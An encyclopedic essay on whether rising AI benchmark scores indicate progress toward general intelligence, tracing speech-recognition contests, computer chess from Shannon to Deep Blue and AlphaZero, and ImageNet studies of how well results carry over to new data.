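# Climbing AI benchmarks: whether rising leaderboard scores point toward general intelligence

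## Benchmarks, leaderboards and what a rising score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or faulty programs to repair. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. Since the late 1980s the field has advanced largely by raising these scores, and technology executives now quote them to shareholders. Some people take the rise as a sign that machines are getting steadily closer to general intelligence, which is roughly competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Critics reply that a system can improve on a test without gaining the target capability, the ability the test is meant to measure. They add that the methods that now score best may never produce general intelligence, however far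 researchers develop them.

Most benchmarks divide their examples into a training set, from which a system learns, and a test set, which it has not seen. Researchers can use the training set however they like, but they measure the system on the test set. Without the split, a program that memorised its examples would get a perfect score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of such a benchmark: a problem, a dataset divided into training and test sets, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard.

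MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has all four. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) gives its usual form as 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The system has to name the digit in each image. On the leaderboard of February 1999, a simple linear classifier got 12% of the test images wrong and the best neural network got 0.7% wrong, which is 70 images. The runners-up got 0.8% wrong, or ten more images. Researchers use the test images as a sample to estimate the error rate on all the digits they might have drawn from the same source. For that estimate to be reliable, the system must not have learned from the test images, the images must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. At an error rate of 0.7%, chance variation in which 10,000 images are drawn typically moves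 the result by about 0.08 percentage points, so a lead of 0.1 points is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

### From speech recognition to the whole field

The method grew out of a funding problem. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed obscurely, and wrote that "No simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained." The letter helped to halt most American work on the subject, according to *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who ran IBM's speech research from 1972. Jelinek's group answered Pierce's criticism by running competing algorithms on the same training and test recordings and computing scores automatically, by a rule fixed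 in advance.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, turned this into a competition between laboratories. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a speech programme at the agency in 1986. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, instead trace the proposal to another programme manager, Allen Sears, in 1985, and have Wayne organising the first contest in 1987. The two entrants were a system built on hand-written rules, from Carnegie Mellon University, and a hidden Markov model, from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that estimates from recorded speech which words most probably produced a given run of sounds. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won by a wide margin the following year, when five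 more teams joined.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) places a collapse in AI funding after this contest and attributes it partly to the result. According to the older histories, money was already short in the mid-1980s, before the contest, and DARPA needed a way to show that its remaining spending was producing something.

Researchers complained that DARPA's regular tests were like going back to kindergarten, but Liberman lists several benefits. Newcomers found a well-defined task with the data supplied, rival groups shared a goal, and funders could watch gradual progress for decades before any product covered its costs. DARPA extended the scheme to text retrieval, machine translation and summarisation, and other fields, including computer vision, adopted it on their own. Koch and Peterson report that a record score eventually became a near-requirement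 for publication at the main machine learning venues. The speech researcher Kenneth Church, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, observed that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour, which he said "enabled hill climbing".

### Hill-climbing

Church borrowed the name from a search method. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky's survey from the early 1960s, describes a machine with several adjustable inputs and one output to maximise. The searcher has no formula for the output, so it tries small changes to the inputs, moves in the direction that raises the output fastest, and repeats until nothing nearby is better. The method is attractive because the work of finding that direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, while the work of an exhaustive search grows far faster.

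The trouble is easy to see on a landscape with two peaks. Here a climber can stand at any of nine positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 11 |

The climber starts at position 1, moves one place at a time and accepts only upward steps. Two steps lead to position 3, at height 8, where the climb ends because both neighbours are lower. Position 8 is higher, at 14, but reaching it one place at a time means first descending to a height of 3, which the rule forbids. A climber who started at position 6 would reach the higher peak, as would one who could jump four places at once, from position 3 to position 7, where the height is 9. Minsky's remedy for a false peak was similarly to force the searcher to try larger changes.

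In the metaphor, the climber is a community of researchers. A position is a method, meaning the full combination of model design, data and training, and a small step is a tweak to it. The height that the climber can read is the benchmark score. Researchers use it as a proxy for the target capability, which is the height that matters but which nobody can read directly.

"The wrong hill" therefore covers two different complaints. One is that the score is accurate but the method has a low limit. The other is that the score no longer tracks capability, so it can rise while capability does not. Evidence for one complaint does not support the other. The first requires signs that the method has stopped improving, or another method that gets further, while the second requires some measure of the capability other than the test.

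Within a decade of the first DARPA contest, speech researchers were already complaining that chasing better scores could trap a field at a local optimum. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that the leading systems had been tuned for years, so almost any really new approach would do worse at first, and a field that pursued only lower error rates would suppress it. Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, pictured error as height on a landscape, where researchers who only walk downhill get stuck in a shallow valley. They added that hardly anyone submitted papers reporting a rise in error, so other researchers didn't learn where a technique fails. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, relays Koch and Peterson's view that career incentives add to the problem, because where only record accuracy leads to a prestigious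 publication, the safest choice is to refine a proven method.

The history also contains evidence on the other side. People switched approaches because of the scores in the 1987 and 1988 contests, after years of argument had failed to persuade them. An approach's prospects can also change. Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, but they started winning only once there was enough computing power and recorded speech to fit them. Liberman wrote that by 2010, decades of minor improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation workable in many applications without any major breakthrough. Someone watching in 1995 could not have told from the rate of improvement how far those methods would go.

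Minsky thought false peaks were the lesser problem. He wrote that on really difficult problems, most small changes make no difference, and the searcher wanders over flat ground. Benchmarks that are too hard have the same weakness, because if every system scores zero, no change looks better than any other.

### Three inferences from a score

People who take a rising score as a sign of approaching general intelligence are making three inferences, usually without separating them:

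1. The score reflects the tested ability.
2. That ability carries over to tasks outside the test.
3. More of the same methods will reach general intelligence.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a measurement implies very little without added assumptions, and a bolder conclusion requires more of them. Digit recognition is a convenient example of how these assumptions can fail one at a time.

If every image of a seven in a collection came through one scanner that left a faint grey line at the edge, a system could learn to identify sevens by detecting the line. It could then get every seven right on the test set too, because those images came through the same scanner, and earn a genuine score without being able to read a seven.

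A system that really does read the digits in the test may still fail elsewhere. MNIST came from government data in which employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups together, then centred the digits and scaled them to a standard size. A high score on MNIST is decent evidence that a system can read tidy digits by both groups. It doesn't show whether a system trained only on the employees' digits could read the students', or whether either system could read a house number photographed at an angle.

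Even if a system could read any digit anywhere, that would not show whether better digit readers will one day hold a conversation or plan a journey. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on language and computers, called the belief that they will "the fallacy of the first step". Koch and Peterson also repeat the computer scientist Stuart Dreyfus's version, in which the first primate to climb a tree claims to have made a start on flying to the moon.

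A failure early in the list means the score is no evidence for what comes later, though what comes later may still be true. The method behind the grey-line system, for example, might turn out to be excellent with better data.

Researchers use five terms to discuss these problems. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A *shortcut* is a pattern in the test data, like the grey line, that lets a model answer correctly without the target capability. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, a constant worry now that models learn from huge, barely filtered collections of web pages. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks or data other than those researchers optimised for, and anyone claiming that an ability carries over has to demonstrate it. *Saturation* means that top scores are so close to the ceiling that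 the benchmark no longer separates systems. MNIST has reached this point. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the best current accuracy at about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to its target once people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Church (2017) puts it more briefly as "Whatever you measure, you get" in *Emerging trends*, a column complaining that the research literature was turning into one giant leaderboard.

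A small calculation shows how much worse. Suppose a new system beats the old one by *G* points, and that this observed gain is the sum of a real part *R*, which would show up on any fair test of the ability, and a test-specific part *T*, which comes from luck or from tuning to the quirks of this one test:

*G* = *R* + *T*

Suppose *R* and *T* are independent and have the same distribution. Then, given only *G*, their expected values are equal and add up to *G*, so each is *G*/2. On average, a four-point gain on the leaderboard reflects a real gain of two points.

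The half depends on the two parts varying equally. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the general rule is

expected *R* = *G* × Var(*R*) / (Var(*R*) + Var(*T*))

where Var stands for variance. Optimisation enters here. As researchers learn the habits of a test, they find more ways to gain points on it that are worth nothing elsewhere, and the variance of *T* grows. When it is three times that of *R*, the same four points contain one real point. The shape of the distributions matters too. If test-specific gains are usually tiny and very occasionally enormous, as they might be when answers leak into the training data, then an enormous gain is probably almost all *T*, even if the variances are equal.

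In the bell-curve model, the size of a gain is more misleading than the ranking. Halving every gain still leaves the larger ones larger, so the higher-ranked system is still more likely to be the better one. Moritz Hardt reports a consistent pattern in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In image recognition, rankings of models largely held up on new data, but their accuracies did not. Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks and still thinks they drove the field forward. When the margins are thin, though, the higher-ranked system will often turn out to be the worse one. *Position* (2026), which argues that research should value ideas over marginal leaderboard gains, cites findings that the random settings at the start of training can affect results more than the improvements that papers report.

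### Which general intelligence?

Whether more of the same methods will get there depends on where "there" is, and at least three definitions are in use.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can compute that sum exactly, so any actual test is a rough sample of it. François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, since enough prior knowledge or practice can produce skill at almost any single task. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

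Suppose a company collects a million worked examples from each of a thousand occupations and trains a model that does most of those jobs better than people do. The model would more or less meet OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, provided that it could work without much supervision. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the model gets credit for every environment in which it does well, however it acquired the skill, but most possible environments resemble no job at all, and its performance in them is unknown. Under Chollet's definition, the million examples per occupation count heavily against the model, and the test would be how well it handles a new occupation after seeing three examples. A second model that could learn unfamiliar puzzles from three examples but knew no law, medicine or accounting would do well by Chollet's definition and fail OpenAI's.

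## Computer chess: reaching the top of one benchmark

For decades, many researchers expected to learn something important about intelligence in general from a machine that could beat the world chess champion. Chess is a benchmark in a loose sense, with the game as the task and the result as the score. A program beat the champion in 1997, so the historical record covers the whole climb, including what researchers had produced by the time they reached the top.

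### Why researchers chose chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance. He hoped it would help solve bigger problems, such as translation, logical deduction and military decisions. He chose chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined, a good program looked difficult but achievable, and people generally believed that skilful play took thinking. If a machine played well, Shannon argued, people would have to admit that machines can think or narrow their definition of thinking.

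In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The next year, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, liked to call chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) credited the phrase to Alexander Kronrod, a Russian mathematician who may have used it to answer physicists who complained that his chess match was using their computer time. Geneticists used fruit flies to study inheritance because a generation takes two weeks, thousands fit in a bottle, and the findings also applied to other animals. If chess plays the same role in AI, a chess program is valuable for the ideas that come out of it, and winning tournaments matters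 little.

### How the programs climbed

A program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. The formula for that estimate is called an evaluation function, and Shannon's example was roughly this:

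*f* = 9(*Q* − *Q*′) + 5(*R* − *R*′) + 3(*B* − *B*′ + *N* − *N*′) + (*P* − *P*′) − 0.5(*W* − *W*′) + 0.1(*M* − *M*′)

The letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns and available moves, and the primed letters count Black's. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, and White also has one more weak pawn and six more available moves than Black, the estimate is 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, or about two pawns in White's favour. Shannon guessed the weights for weak pawns and available moves. He gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

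The program then picks its move by minimax, which assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program evaluates nine positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest value. That leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

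Alpha-beta pruning, which came later, gives the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has already found that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move leads to −7. It can drop the second move without checking the other two replies, because Black can already limit White to −7 or worse. If it can also drop the third move after one reply, it evaluates five positions instead of nine. The saving grows with depth. With 30 moves available at every turn, plain minimax evaluates 729 million positions to look six plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Alpha-beta needs about 54,000 if it always tries the best move first, which real programs can only approximate.

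Shannon also described a selective search that follows only the moves that look promising, much as people do. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms let programs that examine every move play better than selective ones.

After that, the obvious way to improve chess programs was to make them search deeper. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories, measured the benefit by playing versions of Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. In results he published in 1982, one extra ply added roughly 200 rating points, with larger gains at shallow depths and smaller ones at greater depths. A player with a 200-point lead should take about 76% of the points in a match. Games between near-identical programs probably exaggerate the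 benefit against other opponents, but the gain was large and engineers could plan around it. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the design of IBM's Deep Blue, presented the problem as a chart of rating against search depth in a talk called *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*.

Deep Thought, Hsu's earlier machine, examined about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips, as Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue*, and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the world champion Garry Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. If each extra ply multiplies the work by five or six, which is about the best possible with alpha-beta search in chess, the speed-up from Deep Thought would allow a search three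 plies deeper. In practice the team used some of the extra speed to follow forced sequences much further than other lines. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, called speed secondary, and the evaluation function on the chips could recognise some 8,000 patterns that the team had specified by hand.

Kasparov beat the first version of Deep Blue in 1996. In May 1997 he lost the rematch by 3½ points to 2½, with one win, two losses and three draws, thirty years later than Simon had forecast. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that the machine was the stronger player, but later programs clearly surpassed the best human players.

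### What the winner could do elsewhere

Chess results are a good measure of chess ability because there is no fixed answer key to memorise and a strong opponent will look for any weakness. Inferring other abilities from them is harder to justify. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that Deep Blue could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won. He thought breadth was the essence of intelligence and concluded that the machine had very little of it.

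McDermott had no patience, though, with people who dismissed the victory because the machine only searched "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence must show how it arises from parts that are not themselves intelligent, as it presumably does from neurons in the brain. Grandmasters can't tell by introspection what their brains are doing when the right move occurs to them, either. Deep Blue's narrowness is therefore a much better argument against it than the mechanical nature of its search.

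McCarthy criticized computer-chess research. In 1989 he divided the community into sportsmen and businessmen, neither of whom had much reason to publish how their programs worked. He was harsher by the time of the Kasparov match. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

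McCarthy named three human methods that programmers had given up or never developed. People consider only a few promising moves, but early programs that tried this sometimes threw out good ones, so programmers switched to examining every move. People also reject a move when a similar one has failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but the method fell out of use. Finally, people divide the board into regions and think about each separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board four times as wide, where he expected people to play almost as well as usual but programs to be unable to search deeply. To make computer chess scientific again, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines.

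One endgame position illustrates McCarthy's worry. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist, published it in 1974 to argue that programs needed an overall plan. White wins by walking the king around a wall of pawns and capturing one of them, which can take ten moves, so a program that looked only five plies ahead could not find the win. In 1989 McCarthy had several programs from that year's world computer championship try the position, and they all solved it by brute force within twenty seconds. A person who understands the plan finds it no harder if the king starts four moves further away, but a program has to search deeper. The programs had passed Berliner's test without acquiring the planning ability it was supposed to detect.

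Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) recount in *Do Zombies Understand?* that AI researchers stopped using chess as a test of understanding once machines had mastered it, and took up Go instead. They call this moving the goalposts, which is fair if people simply refuse to give machines credit. But researchers also had a good reason to move on. Shannon had hoped that work on chess would help solve other problems, such as translation, and it had not helped with translation.

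### The tree climber

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that such successes might lead nowhere. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he criticized two researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he replied, a man up a tree has made progress toward the moon. He later adopted Bar-Hillel's name for the mistake and described it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes that description and gives later examples. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and in 2020 the language model GPT-3 was described as a step toward general intelligence.

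The optimists' argument assumes that programs are getting better at some tasks that take intelligence, and that all such tasks lie on one continuum, differing only in complexity. Dreyfus accepted that programs were improving but denied that the tasks form a continuum. He thought some activities need a different kind of information processing, so no amount of progress on the others would enable programs to do them.

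One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on a horse race. A program can weigh the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, and nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Chess is not open-ended in this way, but Dreyfus also drew a line between games small enough for a computer to work through every possibility, such as noughts and crosses, and games that are too big. He argued that a good chess player first notices that some part of the board looks interesting and only then starts calculating, while programs could only calculate.

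In 1965 the evidence seemed to support Dreyfus. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and he could report that no program played even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game himself to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The explosion of possibilities that he had thought decisive was a real obstacle, but programs overcame it with better algorithms and faster hardware, still relying mostly on calculation. Progress in chess turned out to be continuous, and Dreyfus had mistaken a slow period for the end of it. His claim that there is a break between chess and everyday life is separate, and Deep Blue's victory is no evidence against it.

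His logical point also stands. A climber cannot tell from height alone whether he is on the way to the moon. When Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, it rose 41 feet, lower than many trees. It was still a step toward the moon, because the laws of physics implied that a larger rocket of the same kind would go further, even where there was no air.

AI has no comparable theory, so the evidence has to come from trying its methods on other problems. If one method, given more computing power, began to solve problems unlike those its designers started with, that would support the idea of a continuous path. The support would be stronger if someone had predicted which problems it would solve. If people have to supply new parts for every problem, progress looks more like climbing separate trees. Deep Blue offers little support for a continuous path, because its chips generated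 chess moves and its evaluation function scored chess positions. Go programs were still weak in 1997.

### AlphaZero: one method, three games

The best reply to Dreyfus from game research came twenty years later. In December 2017 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without studying human games or using a hand-built evaluation function.

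AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first the outputs are random. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs a search that concentrates on the lines its network rates highly. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes later searches better, and those searches provide better training examples.

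In DeepMind's full results from 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a champion shogi program and DeepMind's own earlier Go program. In chess it used the sort of selective search McCarthy had wanted back, examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero's rate was still 30,000 times Kasparov's, and its self-play training ran on some 5,000 specialised chips.

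AlphaZero is real evidence that methods carry over from one game to another. It also counts against McCarthy's claim that dividing the board into regions was absolutely necessary for Go, since nobody programmed that step into it. It is weaker evidence for the value of hill-climbing in chess, because its learning method and style of search came mostly from work on Go. The approach behind Deep Blue and Stockfish was not a dead end either. In 2020 Stockfish's developers made the program much stronger by adding a neural network to evaluate positions while keeping alpha-beta search.

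AlphaZero's relevance to general intelligence depends on the difference between a general method, which people can apply to many problems, and a general system, which can itself handle many problems. AlphaZero's training procedure is a fairly general method. In 2022 DeepMind adapted it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices by recasting the search as a game. But the procedure needs exact rules, a clear final score and millions of practice rounds in which losing does no harm, and Dreyfus's gambler has none of these.

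AlphaZero consisted of three separate players, one each for chess, shogi and Go. The shogi network started from random play, as the chess network had, whereas a chess master who takes up shogi already understands a good deal about attacking a king.

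## ImageNet: which results carried over to new data

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. It is the strongest historical case for hill-climbing. Researchers competed for years on the same photographs, and many of the winning methods also worked on other photographs.

A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released the ImageNet collection in 2009. An annual contest from 2010 to 2017 used part of it, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. The extra guesses helped with pictures that show several things, but Freiesleben and Zezulka note that five sensible guesses about a dog sitting on a street still count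 as an error if none is the official label. They cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label.

The winning error was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, reduced it to 15.3%, while the runner-up's error was 26.2%. Their system, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect simple patterns such as edges, then combines those into larger patterns. It learned its filters from the labelled photographs, whereas most of its rivals relied on features that people had designed. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but AlexNet had far more labelled images to learn from, and graphics processors made the training fast enough to be practical. As in speech recognition in 1987, a test result persuaded researchers after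 years of argument had failed to. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants used convolutional networks, and by 2017 the winning error was 2.3%.

### Rebuilding the test set

By then researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for most of a decade, so some of the improvement might have been specific to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set with the original method. They collected photographs with roughly the same upload dates from Flickr, the image-sharing site that the original team had used. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a given category. The researchers mixed some original test images into the grids to measure how often workers picked them, then chose new images with matching selection rates. After removing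 mistakes by hand, they had 10,000 photographs, ten per category.

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. These are top-1 accuracies, which allow only one guess. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, the best model of 2018 scored about as well on the new images as the best model of 2013 had on the old ones. The order of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet was 64th of the tested models on both sets, and the model in first place dropped to third. A straight line fits the results well:

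new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old test should therefore score about 46.4% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 22.2.

Recht and colleagues found a slope above one on ImageNet and a slope of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. If researchers had mainly been learning the quirks of the old images, the slope would have been below one. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on those images, so more of their score would have been spurious, and they would have lost more when the images changed. In the earlier calculation, in which half of every gain was specific to one test, the slope would be about 0.5.

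Harder images can widen the gaps between good models, so a slope of 1.11 doesn't mean that the models had improved more than their scores suggested. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple statistical model in which each network has a level of skill, each image has a level of difficulty, and difficulty follows a bell curve. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, a shift large enough to lower AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0% would lower the best network from 82.9% to about 74%. It actually scored 72.2%. Greater difficulty therefore accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, leaving little for overfitting to explain.

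The new images were harder even though the researchers had tried to match them to the originals. When they used only the images that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. All these images were correctly labelled and came from the same pool. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to noise in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each new candidate, so some images got a high selection rate by luck and were harder to recognise than the originals they were supposed to match. After correcting for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained.

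If tuning on the test images inflated every model's score by the same amount, the slope would not reveal it. Ruling out this kind of overfitting requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, splits its test data this way. Competitors see their scores on one portion throughout a contest, and a secret portion decides the winner. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two portions across more than a hundred competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the private one. However, Kaggle's competitors have more reason to avoid overfitting than a researcher who wants to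 publish an ImageNet record, because they win nothing for a high public score.

### Why reuse did so little damage

The results were better than statistical theory had predicted. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that the usual guarantee for a test set holds only if researchers choose their models without knowing earlier test results. Under that condition, even heavy use does little harm. If researchers wrote down a million models in advance and tested them all on 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet set that most papers used, a standard bound would give 95% confidence that every score was within about 1.3 percentage points of that model's true accuracy.

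The guarantee fails when people use one result to choose the next model. On a test with two categories, someone could submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that scored above 50%, and take a majority vote among them. The combined score would rise without any learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes, citing theoretical work, that this is harder with many categories, and ImageNet has 1,000.

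Avrim Blum and Hardt designed a competition leaderboard, called the Ladder, that updates only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Competitors learn little from failed entries, so they have little to overfit to. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers informally follow a similar rule, building on records and ignoring most other results, which would limit overfitting. Another possible explanation, from Recht and colleagues, is that researchers were choosing among similar networks, all trained by similar methods on the same data. The networks they tested on CIFAR-10 made many of the same mistakes. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favour either explanation.

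### Other pictures and other categories

A new test set made to the old recipe says little about different tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% and tried them on 12 other collections, including food, aircraft, flowers and textures. They did this in three ways:

- They kept the trained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the output of its next-to-last layer. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99.
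- They let the whole network continue training on the new images, which is called fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.96.
- They kept only the network's design and trained it on the new images from scratch. The correlation was 0.55 overall, 0.86 on the larger collections, and too weak on the smaller ones to distinguish from chance.

The 0.99 correlation in the first experiment came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had retrained with the same settings. When they used the versions that other researchers had published, the correlation nearly disappeared because of a handful of training tricks, each of which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Together, the tricks reduced transfer accuracy as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. A researcher who kept every change that raised the ImageNet score would have kept some of these tricks and ended up with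 a network whose fixed features were less useful for other tasks. Fine-tuning removed most of the harm.

The 12 collections were still conventional benchmarks. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while matching its size. They chose 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 images for each from a huge collection of captioned web pictures. Software picked the images by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the selections. The researchers then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s, with the same tuning budget for each.

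All nine models ranked in the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet. Two unrelated rankings of nine would match by chance about once in 363,000 tries. Accuracy also improved by a factor of roughly 1.5 on both datasets, from about 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best model on ImageNet, and from about 40% to 60% on the new dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a very different dataset could have led researchers to the same designs.

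That may be a little generous. The experiment tested designs that were influential and widely available, and people may have adopted them partly because they worked on other data. It didn't include designs that did well on ImageNet and then disappeared. It also started from existing ideas, so it can show that another benchmark would have rewarded the same ideas, but not that researchers using that benchmark would have thought of them.

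### Hardt's case for rankings

In his essay and book, both titled *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes from these studies that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings hold up on new data and accuracies don't. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored statistical advice to restrict the use of their test sets, and benchmarks worked anyway.

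Label errors can distort models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose one model classifies 80% of images correctly and another 70%, and a random fifth of the labels are wrong. Ignoring the rare cases where a mistaken guess matches a mistaken label, the models will score 64% and 56%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still leads, by eight points instead of ten. This is one reason a dataset as messy as Salaudeen and Hardt's could reproduce ImageNet's ranking. The argument assumes that the errors affect all models about equally, so it would fail if one model had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

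Networks in the ImageNet years also mostly learned from the same 1.2 million photographs, which made the comparison fair. Language models learn from different and largely undisclosed collections of web text, so Hardt warns that a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before comparing them. In its introduction to an October 2026 interview with him, Quanta Magazine describes his view of current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

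### Where the gains stopped

ImageNet's photographs are easier to classify than most photographs. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt attribute this to annotators looking at candidate images and keeping the ones that clearly show a category, which favors stereotypical pictures. When Shirali and Hardt assembled images for the same categories by searching captions alone, models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

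In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their own homes, from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, such as a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. Salaudeen and Hardt report that standard ImageNet models lost 40 to 45 points of top-1 accuracy on it. People easily recognise a chair that has fallen over, so these models had learned a narrower concept of a chair than people have.

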